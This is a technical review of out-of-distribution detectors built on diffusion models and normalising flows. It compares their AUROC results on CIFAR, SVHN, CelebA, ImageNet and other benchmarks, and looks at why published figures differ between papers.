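MSMA, DiffPath, SCOPED and one version of GEPC follow DoSE in fitting a density to model statistics of ID images, so a value can count as novel for being too high or too low. DiffPath needs this because its theory predicts that the path statistics will differ between ID and OOD images, but not which will have the larger values. DDPM-OOD, LMD, EigenScore and DUO count only high values as novel. They depend on OOD images scoring higher, which is why the argument over reconstruction error matters for them.

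A detector that uses a fitted density can still rank images the wrong way round. If the ID values are spread out and the OOD values all fall near the peak of the fitted density, the OOD images score as more typical than most ID images. In the comparison by Javid and colleagues, DiffPath had an AUROC of 0.328 on SVHN vs CelebA.

DiffPath and SCOPED avoid DoSE's sensitivity to memorisation on most tasks, because a diffusion model trained only on CelebA can't have memorised the CIFAR-10 or SVHN images used to fit the density. They are still sensitive to it when CelebA is the in-distribution set.

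## Do diffusion detectors beat corrected flows on far shifts?

The two broadest comparisons of flow and diffusion detectors have different results. The best corrected flow ties with the best diffusion detector in the comparison Heng and colleagues published with DiffPath in 2024. In the comparison Javid and colleagues published with DUO in November 2026, every diffusion detector that measures something other than likelihood has a higher average than every flow.

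The averages in the two tables cover different tasks, but eight far tasks appear in both. CIFAR-10 is the ID set in two of them (against SVHN and CelebA), SVHN in three (against CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA), and CelebA in three (against CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN). Averaging over these eight leaves out the tasks that appear in only one table and the near task CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100.

### A tie in the 2024 table

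DoSE and the typicality test use Glow here, and the other four detectors use diffusion models:

| Task | DoSE | MSMA | DiffPath (CelebA model) | LMD | Typicality test | DDPM-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.955 | 0.957 | 0.910 | 0.992 | 0.870 | 0.390 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.897 | 0.557 | 0.848 | 0.659 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.939 | 0.919 | 0.970 | 0.951 |
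| SVHN vs CIFAR-100 | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.965 | 0.945 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.979 | 0.890 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.910 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.634 | 0.795 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.956 | 0.927 | 0.998 | 0.979 | 0.671 | 0.778 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.997 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.636 |
| Sum | 7.779 | 7.741 | 7.674 | 7.207 | 6.940 | 6.140 |
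| Average (sum ÷ 8) | **0.972** | **0.968** | **0.959** | **0.901** | **0.868** | **0.768** |

DoSE and MSMA each win four of the eight tasks, and their averages differ by 0.004. DiffPath is slightly behind both. Other scores do poorly with both kinds of model. On Glow, WAIC averages 0.610 and the likelihood ratio 0.525. On diffusion models, the raw NLL averages 0.669 and the complexity correction 0.452. The choice of score therefore matters far more in this table than the choice between a flow and a diffusion model.

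On the nine tasks that DoSE, MSMA and DiffPath share, DoSE and MSMA both average 0.928 and DiffPath averages 0.918. The printed averages are 0.945 for MSMA, 0.931 for DiffPath and 0.928 for DoSE, and Heng and colleagues conclude that DiffPath outperforms every baseline except MSMA. But DoSE has no results on Textures, so its printed average covers only the nine shared tasks, while the other two cover twelve. The three extra tasks are easy for the diffusion detectors, with averages of 0.994 for MSMA and 0.968 for DiffPath.

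DiffPath's 0.959 also depends on using a diffusion model trained on CelebA, which is the ID or OOD set in five of the eight far tasks. The same paper reports averages over these tasks of 0.856 with a model trained on ImageNet, 0.854 with one trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.831 with one trained on SVHN, all below the typicality test on Glow. On CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, none of these three models does better than chance. DiffPath faces a harder problem than Glow in one respect, because it uses one network for every ID set, while Glow is trained separately on each. MSMA also trains a separate model for each ID set, so its tie with DoSE is the fairer comparison of the two families.

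The Glow figures come from earlier work. Heng and colleagues credit the typicality, WAIC and likelihood-ratio rows to a 2020 paper by Morningstar and colleagues, and the DoSE row matches that paper's results for the SVM version of DoSE on the CIFAR-10 tasks. Heng and colleagues ran their own implementations of MSMA, LMD and DDPM-OOD, based on open-source code. The tie is therefore between flows that one group tested in 2020 and diffusion models that another group tested four years later, possibly on differently prepared images.

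Several corrected likelihoods are missing or appear in a weak form:

- **Complexity correction on Glow.** The table has results only for CIFAR-10 as the ID set. On the two far tasks among them, the correction averages 0.907, about the same as DiffPath's 0.904 but below MSMA's 0.979. The empty cells probably flatter it, because Osada and colleagues found that a corrected flow inverts when SVHN is the ID set.
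- **Likelihood ratio.** The table applies it only to Glow, where it fails on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. The 0.931 that Ren and colleagues got there with PixelCNN++ is slightly above DiffPath's 0.910.
- **Autoregressive models.** There are none in the table, with or without a correction.

The table also includes three energy-based models, which learn an unnormalised density. Like the complexity correction, they have results only for CIFAR-10 as the ID set, and none exceeds 0.910 on a far task.

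### SCOPED and GEPC against the same baselines

Barkley and colleagues and Rouzoumka and colleagues took over these baseline figures when they introduced SCOPED and GEPC. Both papers drop Textures and average over the remaining nine tasks, so their printed averages at least compare like with like:

| Detector | Printed average, nine tasks | Average, eight far tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DoSE on Glow | 0.928 | 0.972 |
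| MSMA | 0.928 | 0.968 |
| DiffPath (CelebA model) | 0.918 | 0.959 |
| GEPC | 0.908 | 0.952 |
| SCOPED | 0.892 | 0.945 |
| Typicality test on Glow | 0.832 | 0.868 |

Neither of the new diffusion detectors, SCOPED and GEPC, beats DoSE. On far shifts they come within 0.03 AUROC of it, and most of the gap comes from the tasks without CelebA. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, SCOPED gets 0.814 and GEPC 0.842, compared with 0.955 for DoSE. GEPC does better on faces, with an AUROC of 0.999 or 1.000 on all five tasks that involve CelebA, the dataset its diffusion model was trained on.

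Barkley and colleagues also report an "oracle" version of SCOPED, which uses the single noise level with the highest AUROC on each task. This version can't be deployed, because choosing the level requires the OOD images. Its average AUROC over the eight far tasks is 0.966, slightly below the 0.972 for DoSE. A better choice of noise level alone would therefore not put SCOPED clearly ahead of the best flow.

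Contrary to Rouzoumka and colleagues' description, the diffusion baselines in GEPC's table don't all run on a single CelebA model, so the detectors differ in more than how they score an image. The figures for MSMA, LMD and DDPM-OOD are identical to those of Heng and colleagues, who say that these methods need a separate model for each ID set. The CelebA training data is therefore held fixed in the comparison with DiffPath and SCOPED, but not in the comparison with MSMA.

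### A large diffusion lead in the 2026 table

The typicality test and DoSE, in the last two columns, again use Glow:

| Task | DUO | DiffPathV2 | EigenScore | DDPM-OOD | GEPC | DiffPath | Typicality test | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.986 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.944 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.752 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.872 | 0.862 | 0.873 | 0.642 | 0.935 | 0.885 | 0.469 | 0.456 |
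| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.995 | 0.969 | 0.992 | 0.963 | 0.866 | 0.919 | 0.957 | 0.911 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-100 | 0.994 | 0.975 | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.872 | 0.941 | 0.961 | 0.904 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.996 | 0.883 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.865 | 0.328 | 0.994 | 0.956 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.922 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.676 | 0.630 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 0.655 | 0.615 |
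| CelebA vs SVHN | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.888 | 0.992 | 0.953 | 0.964 | 0.773 | 0.808 |
| Sum | 7.843 | 7.465 | 7.448 | 7.359 | 7.123 | 6.766 | 6.199 | 6.032 |
| Average (sum ÷ 8) | **0.980** | **0.933** | **0.931** | **0.920** | **0.890** | **0.846** | **0.775** | **0.754** |

The diffusion detectors LMD and SCOPED average 0.843 and 0.834, and both beat the best flow result, the typicality test's 0.775. WAIC, the only other flow detector, averages 0.761. Diffusion likelihoods do worse than either flow detector, at about 0.63 for the raw NLL and 0.62 after the complexity correction.

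DUO's 0.047 lead over DiffPathV2 is too large to be sampling error. Javid and colleagues tested 500 ID and 500 OOD images per task, which gives an AUROC near 0.93 a standard error of a little under 0.01, and averaging over eight tasks reduces the error further. Across five random seeds, DUO's average over all twelve tasks in their benchmark had a standard deviation of only 0.005. The 0.002 difference between DiffPathV2 and EigenScore is within sampling error.

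The flows trail the diffusion detectors mainly when CIFAR-10 or CelebA is the ID set. With SVHN as the ID set, the typicality test averages 0.971, better than GEPC or DiffPath and not far below DUO's 0.995. A flow's raw likelihood already works well on the SVHN tasks, so this result is weak evidence that the correction helps.

The table has no complexity-corrected flow, likelihood ratio or autoregressive model. Its "input complexity" row applies the correction of Serrà and colleagues to a diffusion model. It also omits the newer flow detectors that Osada, Kamkari and Dauncey and their colleagues published in 2024. The most important missing diffusion detector is MSMA, which had the highest average of any diffusion detector in the 2024 table. DUO may well be better than MSMA, but these tables don't compare the two.

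### Two sets of Glow results

The Glow rows in the 2026 table (DoSE, the typicality test and WAIC) had already appeared in the 2025 EigenScore paper by Shoushtari and colleagues. The figures match to three decimals on all twelve tasks, as do those for DDPM-OOD, LMD and DiffPath. Javid and colleagues say they followed the EigenScore protocol wherever possible, and Shoushtari is an author of both papers.

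All five papers therefore rely on two sets of Glow results. DiffPath, SCOPED and GEPC use the 2020 measurements by Morningstar's group, in which DoSE averages 0.972. EigenScore and DUO use the 2025 measurements, in which DoSE averages 0.754. The averages probably differ because the two groups trained Glow or prepared the images differently. Papers that use the same set of results share their baseline figures, so agreement among them does not count as replication.

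The conclusion depends heavily on which set of DoSE figures is used. If the 2020 figures replaced those in the 2026 table, DUO would still have the highest average, but its lead over the best flow would shrink from 0.205 to 0.008. DUO would win six of the eight tasks and lose clearly on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, with 0.872 against 0.995. On average, DoSE would beat every diffusion detector in the table except DUO. The substitution mixes test conditions, so it can't establish which detector is better, but it does show that the large diffusion lead comes mainly from the low flow scores, since no diffusion detector in either table is far above 0.972.

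### CIFAR-100 as the ID set

The eight shared tasks leave out two far tasks from the 2026 table, both with CIFAR-100 as the ID set. They are harder than the rest for almost every detector:

| Detector | CIFAR-100 vs CelebA | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | Average, all ten far tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | 0.544 | 0.839 | 0.923 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.496 | 0.870 | 0.873 |
| DiffPathV2 | 0.513 | 0.724 | 0.870 |
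| EigenScore | 0.427 | 0.661 | 0.854 |
| GEPC | 0.563 | 0.717 | 0.840 |
| DiffPath | 0.887 | 0.724 | 0.838 |
| SCOPED | 0.821 | 0.582 | 0.807 |
| WAIC on Glow | 0.530 | 0.782 | 0.740 |
| DoSE on Glow | 0.520 | 0.777 | 0.733 |
| Typicality test on Glow | 0.464 | 0.648 | 0.731 |

DUO still leads across the ten tasks but barely beats chance at telling faces from CIFAR-100 photographs. DiffPath and SCOPED, which use models trained on faces, do much better there. On CIFAR-100 vs SVHN, DoSE and WAIC beat every diffusion detector in the table except DUO and DDPM-OOD, even with the low 2025 Glow results. CIFAR-100's greater variety may be part of the difficulty, because a model trained on a hundred classes is less likely to score any one picture as unusual.

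### One statistic or several

The best detectors in the two tables, DoSE, MSMA and DUO, all combine several measurements. The papers contain enough results to compare single measurements with combinations over the same eight far tasks:

| Model and source of the figures | Single measurement | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| Glow, 2020 measurements | typicality test, 0.868 | DoSE, 0.972 |
| DiffPath, CelebA model | one-number version, 0.848 | six-number version, 0.959 |
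| DiffPath, ImageNet model | one-number version, 0.837 | six-number version, 0.856 |
| DUO | reconstruction only, 0.814; sensitivity only, 0.923 | both, 0.980 |

Using several measurements instead of one raised the average by about 0.10 on Glow and 0.11 for DiffPath with the CelebA model. Both gains are much larger than the gap between DoSE and MSMA. But DiffPath with the ImageNet model gained only 0.02, and the 2025 Glow results showed no gain, with DoSE scoring slightly below the typicality test.

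DUO benefits from combining reconstruction error with feature sensitivity because each is strong where the other is weak. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, reconstruction error alone gets 0.148, a strongly inverted ranking, while sensitivity gets 0.988. With SVHN as the ID set, reconstruction error gets at least 0.993 on all three tasks, while sensitivity gets only 0.861 to 0.900. The exact weighting matters little, since equal weights on every task would average 0.983, slightly more than DUO averages with the weights it chooses from ID data. Without reconstruction error, DUO would be about level with EigenScore and DDPM-OOD, so its lead in the 2026 table depends on the combination.

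Flow detectors could also improve by combining more statistics, since DoSE isn't limited to the three it uses with Glow. A fair comparison would use a similar number of statistics for each model family, but neither table reports one.

### Larger images and other data

All the tasks so far use small images, mostly 32 by 32 pixels. Javid and colleagues also tested diffusion detectors on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels and on FFHQ, a collection of human faces, at 256 by 256. The OOD sets for the faces were AFHQ, which shows animal faces, and a set of microscope images. A dash means that they report no result:

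| Detector | ImageNet vs SVHN | ImageNet vs Textures | FFHQ vs AFHQ | FFHQ vs microscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | 0.952 | 0.813 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| EigenScore | 0.755 | 0.709 | 0.532 | 0.899 |
| DiffPath | 0.753 | 0.699 | 0.593 | 0.998 |
| DiffPathV2 | 0.547 | 0.860 | – | – |
| LMD | 0.901 | 0.486 | 0.485 | 0.552 |
| GEPC | – | – | 0.818 | 0.834 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.208 | 0.570 | – | – |

DUO has the highest average on both ID sets, 0.882 on ImageNet and 0.999 on FFHQ. The other detectors that do well on small images often do worse on larger ones. EigenScore averages 0.931 on the eight far tasks but is close to chance at telling human faces from animal faces. DDPM-OOD gets 0.944 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN in the 2026 table but falls below chance when ImageNet replaces CIFAR-10. A detector that has done well only at 32 by 32 pixels therefore needs testing on larger images before anyone relies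 on it for them.

Javid and colleagues ran no flow in either experiment, so the results show DUO's advantage over other diffusion detectors but don't compare it with corrected flows. A flow might have done badly on ImageNet, where Dauncey and colleagues got some inverted rankings from the typicality test. But they got them with a diffusion model as well as with Glow, and nobody tried DoSE on ImageNet.

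The remaining far tests also include no flow. With CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID sets, Javid and colleagues compared four diffusion detectors on Textures and on two collections of scene photographs, LSUN and iSUN. DUO averaged 0.893 and EigenScore 0.848, but EigenScore won all four tasks with scenes, and DUO's higher average came entirely from Textures. On recordings of simulated robots, DUO separated random movements from those of partly trained controllers with an AUROC of at least 0.997. Barkley and colleagues report perfect separation for SCOPED on a different set of robot tasks. A flow would take little compute to train on robot data like this, which consists of simple recordings of positions and movements.

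## Does any of these detectors work on near shifts?

Most published near-shift results are for CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, where most detectors do little better than random guessing. In the table by Heng and colleagues, DoSE has an AUROC of 0.571, and the other flow detectors, excluding the complexity correction, score between 0.520 and 0.548. The diffusion detectors range from 0.519 to 0.615. MSMA scores highest, and DiffPath scores 0.590 with its CelebA model. Flows and diffusion models perform about equally on this pair, as they did on far shifts in the same table, where both were more useful.

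If the scores of both datasets follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.60 would catch about 10 percent of the unfamiliar images while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the familiar ones. A detector with an AUROC of 0.88 would catch about half of the unfamiliar images at the same false-alarm rate.

Improved CD, an energy-based model, scores 0.830 and the complexity correction on Glow scores 0.736, both clearly higher than the other entries in the table. The table has no results for Improved CD with any other ID set, so it is unclear whether its score carries over to others. Another benchmark listing gives 0.535 for the complexity correction, but Serrà and colleagues got that result with PixelCNN++, so the two figures don't conflict.

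The Glow figure is too favourable because its in-distribution scores come from training images. Even held-out CIFAR-10 photographs got an AUROC of 0.618 against those images. If the scores again follow bell curves of equal width, the two figures imply an AUROC of about 0.63 for CIFAR-100 against held-out CIFAR-10 photographs, which is close to MSMA's 0.615.

### Two diffusion detectors reach 0.88

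EigenScore and DUO do much better in one direction. Javid and colleagues tested both orders of the CIFAR pair, and also used TinyImageNet as a near OOD set for six of the diffusion detectors:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.899 | 0.755 |
| DUO | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.952 | 0.855 |
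| DDPM-OOD | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.570 | 0.457 |
| LMD | 0.601 | 0.569 | 0.592 | 0.558 |
| GEPC | 0.582 | 0.427 | 0.634 | 0.629 |
| DiffPath | 0.554 | 0.475 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Typicality test on Glow | 0.558 | 0.538 | – | – |
| DoSE on Glow | 0.504 | 0.491 | – | – |
| WAIC on Glow | 0.476 | 0.502 | – | – |

With 500 images from each dataset, the standard error is about 0.01 for an AUROC near 0.88 and a little under 0.02 for one near 0.65. EigenScore and DUO differ too little on the CIFAR pair to be ranked. Both beat every other detector by more than 0.25 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, which is far too much to be chance.

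EigenScore and DUO differ from DDPM-OOD and LMD in measuring how strongly the network responds to small changes in the image. On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, DUO's measure of this sensitivity alone gets 0.861, and its reconstruction error alone gets 0.601. In the reverse direction they get 0.633 and 0.524. DUO needed both measurements to lead on far shifts, but sensitivity accounts for nearly all of its performance on this pair. A better diffusion model probably isn't why EigenScore and DUO score higher, because Shoushtari and colleagues ran DDPM-OOD and LMD with diffusion models from the same training framework as EigenScore's, and both stayed near 0.6.

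Near shifts also require light noise. When Shoushtari and colleagues extended EigenScore from five noise levels to ten by adding heavier noise, its AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.819 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 and from 0.635 to 0.578 on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. On SVHN vs CIFAR-10, it barely changed, from 0.990 to 0.987. Heavy noise hides the details that distinguish one kind of animal from another, but house numbers and CIFAR-10 images still differ in overall layout.

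Sensitivity may work because a CIFAR-100 image lies between kinds of image that the CIFAR-10 model has learned, like a point on the midplane between the two sheets. A small change could then push the network from one interpretation to another. To look for this in the trained network, Javid and colleagues sorted the intermediate activations of CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters, then checked whether the changes that affected the activations most also changed which cluster an image belonged to. The match was better than with random combinations of the activations. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't establish that CIFAR-100 images lie between clusters more often than CIFAR-10 images do.

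A result for SCOPED suggests that the cause could be simpler. Without its sign factor, SCOPED scored an AUROC of 0.863 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, using a diffusion model that Barkley and colleagues had trained only on faces. That model could not have learned what CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles look like, so the density fitted to its outputs must have picked up some other regularity in the photographs, perhaps a statistical one. A high AUROC on this pair therefore does not prove that a detector recognises unfamiliar objects.

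### Why is the reverse direction harder?

EigenScore and DUO scores depend on which images the model trained on, since both detectors stay above chance when the datasets are swapped, with AUROCs of 0.642 and 0.657. If they measured only a fixed property of the images, such as complexity, the swap would invert the ranking, and an AUROC of 0.88 would become 0.12.

A fixed difference between the datasets could still explain part of the asymmetry, because it would add to the effect of unfamiliarity in one direction and subtract from it in the other. If unfamiliarity had the same effect on both models, converting each AUROC to a distance between bell curves and averaging the two directions would remove the fixed difference. This gives about 0.78 for both detectors.

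However, the two models probably don't respond equally to unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-100 model is also worse on other OOD sets, which a difference specific to the CIFAR pair can't explain. When CIFAR-100 replaces CIFAR-10 as the ID set, AUROC on Textures and the two sets of scene photographs, LSUN and iSUN, falls by 0.11 to 0.12 for DUO and by 0.10 to 0.13 for EigenScore.

Rotating or flipping ID images also raised DUO's sensitivity score less with the CIFAR-100 model than with the CIFAR-10 model, by an average of 1.3 ID standard deviations compared with 2.6. The size of this increase is a poor predictor of detection performance in general, since it was even smaller with the SVHN model (1.1), where DUO works very well.

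The breadth of the training data is a likely cause. CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles, so the plants, household objects and scenes in CIFAR-100 are new to a model trained on it. CIFAR-100 already contains many animals and vehicles, so a model trained on it is less likely to respond unusually to CIFAR-10.

DUO shows a stronger version of the same asymmetry on recordings of three simulated robots. The "medium" recordings come from a partly trained controller, while the "medium-replay" recordings come from its whole training up to that level, so they also include clumsier movements.

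| Robot | Medium vs medium-replay | Medium-replay vs medium |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.869 | 0.513 |
| Hopper | 0.991 | 0.579 |
| Walker2d | 0.940 | 0.516 |

Javid and colleagues explain the near-chance results by the medium recordings' resemblance to a subgroup of the medium-replay ones. Training a detector on the medium-replay set therefore already covers most of what the medium set contains. The CIFAR datasets overlap less, which would fit an AUROC of about 0.65 instead of 0.5.

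EigenScore's protocol explains very little of the asymmetry. Shoushtari and colleagues used OOD validation images to choose noise levels and averaging methods separately for each pair, and reported 0.884 and 0.652 for the two directions. With the same settings for every pair, they got 0.869 and 0.635. Javid and colleagues reran it with default settings and got 0.880 and 0.642. The gap between the two directions is 0.23 or 0.24 in all three cases. Using outlier images to choose DUO's layer and noise levels widened its gap slightly, raising the first direction to 0.898 and lowering the second to 0.645.

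### Is TinyImageNet a near shift?

The TinyImageNet results can make a detector look better at near shifts than it is. DiffPath gets 0.993 and 0.995 on the two TinyImageNet tasks but 0.554 and 0.475 on the CIFAR pair. Its average over all four is 0.754, third behind DUO's 0.835 and EigenScore's 0.794. On the CIFAR pair alone, it averages 0.515, below LMD and DDPM-OOD.

Javid and colleagues suggest that DiffPath's statistics are especially suited to TinyImageNet, but the original DiffPath paper reports a much weaker result. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and an ImageNet model, Heng and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.607 over CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Their main table gives this version 0.580 on CIFAR-100, so its AUROC on TinyImageNet should be about 0.63. The jump to 0.993 could come from the two papers' different diffusion models or from resizing, because TinyImageNet images are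 larger than CIFAR images and have to be shrunk to fit the detector.

EigenScore's results on TinyImageNet also vary between papers. Shoushtari and colleagues report 0.973 with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set and 0.888 with CIFAR-100, compared with 0.899 and 0.755 in the later rerun. The two papers agree to within 0.01 on the CIFAR pair.

Corrected flows do well on TinyImageNet too. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the complexity correction with JPEG2000 reached 0.875 on Glow. Osada and colleagues' mixture of compressed length and latent density reached 0.886 on Glow and 0.935 on ResFlow, compared with DUO's 0.952. The flow results on CIFAR-100 are all much lower. File size helps a lot in telling TinyImageNet from CIFAR-10, so this pair isn't a good test of whether a detector notices unfamiliar objects. File size helps less on the CIFAR pair, so the diffusion advantage is clearer there.

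### Classifiers on OpenOOD

Classifier-based detectors are the usual choice for near shifts, and the public benchmark OpenOOD includes many of them. Heng and colleagues compared DiffPath with four that work with an already trained classifier and use no outlier data. One, the nearest-neighbour detector (KNN), takes an image's features from just before the classifier's final layer and measures their distance to those of nearby training images. The other three, ViM, KLM and DICE, use the classifier's features or outputs in other ways.

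The benchmark gives one average for each ID set. With CIFAR-10, the OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. With TinyImageNet, they are NINCO and the hard split of SSB, two collections of images from classes outside the ID set:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 as ID | TinyImageNet as ID |
|---|---|---|
| KNN | 0.907 | 0.816 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.787 |
| KLM | 0.792 | 0.808 |
| DICE | 0.783 | 0.818 |
| DiffPath (ImageNet model) | 0.607 | 0.845 |

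DiffPath scores far below all four classifiers with CIFAR-10 as the ID set, but above all four with TinyImageNet. Heng and colleagues suggest that classifiers have an advantage on near shifts because they must learn the fine details that separate one class from another. A generative model is trained to fit the images as a whole, not to pick out small differences in shape between classes. Unlike DiffPath, classifiers need labelled ID images.

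This explanation fits the CIFAR-10 column but not the TinyImageNet one. DiffPath may have had an advantage on TinyImageNet because its diffusion model was trained on ImageNet, the source of TinyImageNet's photographs. DiffPath's own tests on other datasets show that it often does better when the diffusion model has been trained on the ID images.

The results for EigenScore and DUO are harder to reconcile with the explanation. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, their AUROCs on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet average 0.890 and 0.914 respectively, about the same as ViM and KNN, although their diffusion models were trained without labels. The comparison is loose because the experiments prepared and selected the images differently, and DUO's 0.952 on TinyImageNet raises its average. Still, diffusion training evidently gives the network some information that separates these datasets, even if a likelihood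 or a reconstruction error doesn't reveal it.

### Modelling features instead of pixels

A generative detector can get class-related features without training its own classifier by taking them from a pre-trained encoder, a network that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on such lists in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. They argue that images with similar colours and textures lie close together in pixel space whatever they show, while a good encoder groups images by content. An image whose features have low density should then show unfamiliar content.

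If the probability flow ODE carries an image's feature list $z_0$ to a noise-like list $z_1$, the likelihood of $z_0$ is

$$\log p_0(z_0) = \log p_1(z_1) + \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot f_\theta(z_t,t)\,dt,$$

where $f_\theta$ gives the direction and speed of the path. The first term is the density of the noise at $z_1$. The integral takes the place of a flow's log-determinant. The novelty score is the negative of this log-likelihood, with no correction for complexity.

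In a first test, Ding and colleagues found the familiar inversion on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN with a diffusion model trained on pixels. A second diffusion model, trained on features of the CIFAR-10 photographs, ranked the datasets correctly. A classifier trained with CIFAR-10's labels produced these features, so the improvement could come from using features, from the labels, or from both.

Their larger experiments include encoders that learned without labels. The ID set is ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the near OOD set is ImageNet-O. This isn't an OpenOOD task, so the figures can't go beside the ones above. They compared the diffusion likelihood with KNN and with Residual, which measures how much of a feature list falls outside the main directions of variation in the training data:

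| Encoder | Encoder's training images | Diffusion likelihood | KNN | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ImageNet-1K, no labels | 0.664 | 0.686 | 0.696 |
| DINO | ImageNet-1K, no labels | 0.798 | 0.816 | 0.820 |
| DINOv2 | LVD-142M, no labels | 0.860 | 0.867 | 0.832 |

Changing the encoder matters much more than changing the detector. Switching from MAE to DINOv2 improves the diffusion likelihood by 0.196, while the three detectors differ by at most 0.035 with any one encoder. Even with DINOv2, the best encoder, thresholds that accept 95 percent of ID images also accept many ImageNet-O images, 63 percent with the diffusion likelihood and 58 percent with KNN.

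The MAE and DINO encoders were trained only on unlabelled ID images, so they fit the strict unsupervised setting. DINOv2 was trained on a much larger outside collection, which may have included images similar to the OOD ones. Part of its advantage could come from this broader training data. A fair comparison with EigenScore or DUO would use an encoder trained only on ID images. The best such result here is 0.820, from Residual on DINO features.

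Feature likelihoods can also be higher for OOD images than for in-distribution ones. With MAE features, the diffusion likelihood had an AUROC of 0.414 on iNaturalist, a far OOD set of plant photographs. KNN and Residual were also below chance, at 0.480 and 0.425. With DINOv2 features, all three exceeded 0.99 on the same images. Using features instead of pixels therefore helps only if the encoder separates the relevant kinds of content.

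Ding and colleagues tested a shift that is near in a practical sense, treating microscope images of tissue without tumours as ID and images with tumours as OOD. The diffusion likelihood's performance depended on the encoder. It scored 0.613 with DINO, which learned from everyday photographs, and 0.815 and 0.894 with two encoders trained on pathology images. KNN scored 0.853 and 0.884 with the same two pathology encoders, so the diffusion model was behind on one and slightly ahead on the other.

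Detectors can reconstruct features as well as pixels. Yang and colleagues published a detector in 2024 that uses a diffusion model for layer-by-layer semantic reconstruction. Javid and colleagues mention it but don't include it in their comparisons.

The comparisons with label-free encoders include no flow, so it is still unknown whether a flow would do as well on the same features. It might, because the probability flow ODE is itself a continuous flow, and flows and diffusion models performed about equally on pixels when they used the same corrected likelihood. On DINOv2 features, the diffusion likelihood averaged 0.932 over all four OOD sets, while KNN, which fits no density model, averaged 0.931. Since replacing the diffusion model with a distance to nearby training images lowered the average by only 0.001, replacing it with a flow probably wouldn't lower it much either.

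## Why does the same detector score so differently from paper to paper?

CIFAR-10 vs SVHN is the most common test of a novelty detector. Both datasets come as 32 by 32 pixel images, so nobody has to resize anything. Even so, published AUROCs for the same detector on this pair differ by as much as 0.86. The table compares three papers:

| Detector | Goodier and Campbell, 2023 | Heng and colleagues, 2024 | Javid and colleagues, 2026 |
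|---|---|---|---|
| WAIC | 1.000 | 0.143 | 0.760 |
| DoSE on Glow | 0.973 | 0.955 | 0.752 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.912 | 0.064 | – |
| Typicality test on Glow | – | 0.870 | 0.714 |
| Diffusion NLL | 0.941 | 0.091 | 0.545 |
| Diffusion NLL, complexity-corrected | – | 0.921 | 0.540 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.979 (probably) | 0.390 | 0.944 |
| LMD | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.821 |
| MSMA | 0.991 | 0.957 | – |
| DiffPath (CelebA model) | – | 0.910 | 0.729 |

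### Copied figures

The three papers copied many of these numbers from different older papers. The WAIC row compares three separately trained ensembles. Choi and colleagues reported the original 1.000, Morningstar and colleagues got 0.143 in a failed replication, and Shoushtari and colleagues got 0.760 from five Glows they trained in 2025.

The likelihood ratio row mixes two kinds of model. Goodier and Campbell credit the 0.912 to Ren and colleagues, who used PixelCNN++, while the 0.064 is for Glow. In the DoSE row, 0.973 and 0.955 come from the same 2020 paper, which estimated the density with kernels for the first score and a support vector machine for the second. Shoushtari and colleagues used kernels, so their 0.752 should be compared with the 0.973. DoSE's drop is slightly larger when both scores use kernels, so the choice of density estimate can't explain it.

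DDPM-OOD's original figure is probably 0.979, the score in the "DDPM + SSIM" row of Goodier and Campbell's table. They describe three diffusion detectors based on reconstruction, and the table lists the other two by name, so this row should be DDPM-OOD, the detector by Graham and colleagues. However, the text describes that detector's distance measure as a mixture of pixel error and LPIPS, a perceptual distance, not SSIM. If the row is DDPM-OOD, the 0.944 roughly reproduces the original and the 0.390 is the outlier.

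Both later groups used the published DDPM-OOD code, so the difference probably comes from the diffusion models or the settings. The mixed distance measure could make the result sensitive to either, though nobody has tested this explanation. Plain pixel error ranks this pair backwards, with an AUROC of 0.148 in the tests by Javid and colleagues, so a detector that gives pixel error more weight would come closer to ranking the pair backwards too.

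### One likelihood, several AUROCs

The diffusion NLL should be simpler, because it involves no fitted density and no perceptual distance. It still ranges from 0.091 to 0.941.

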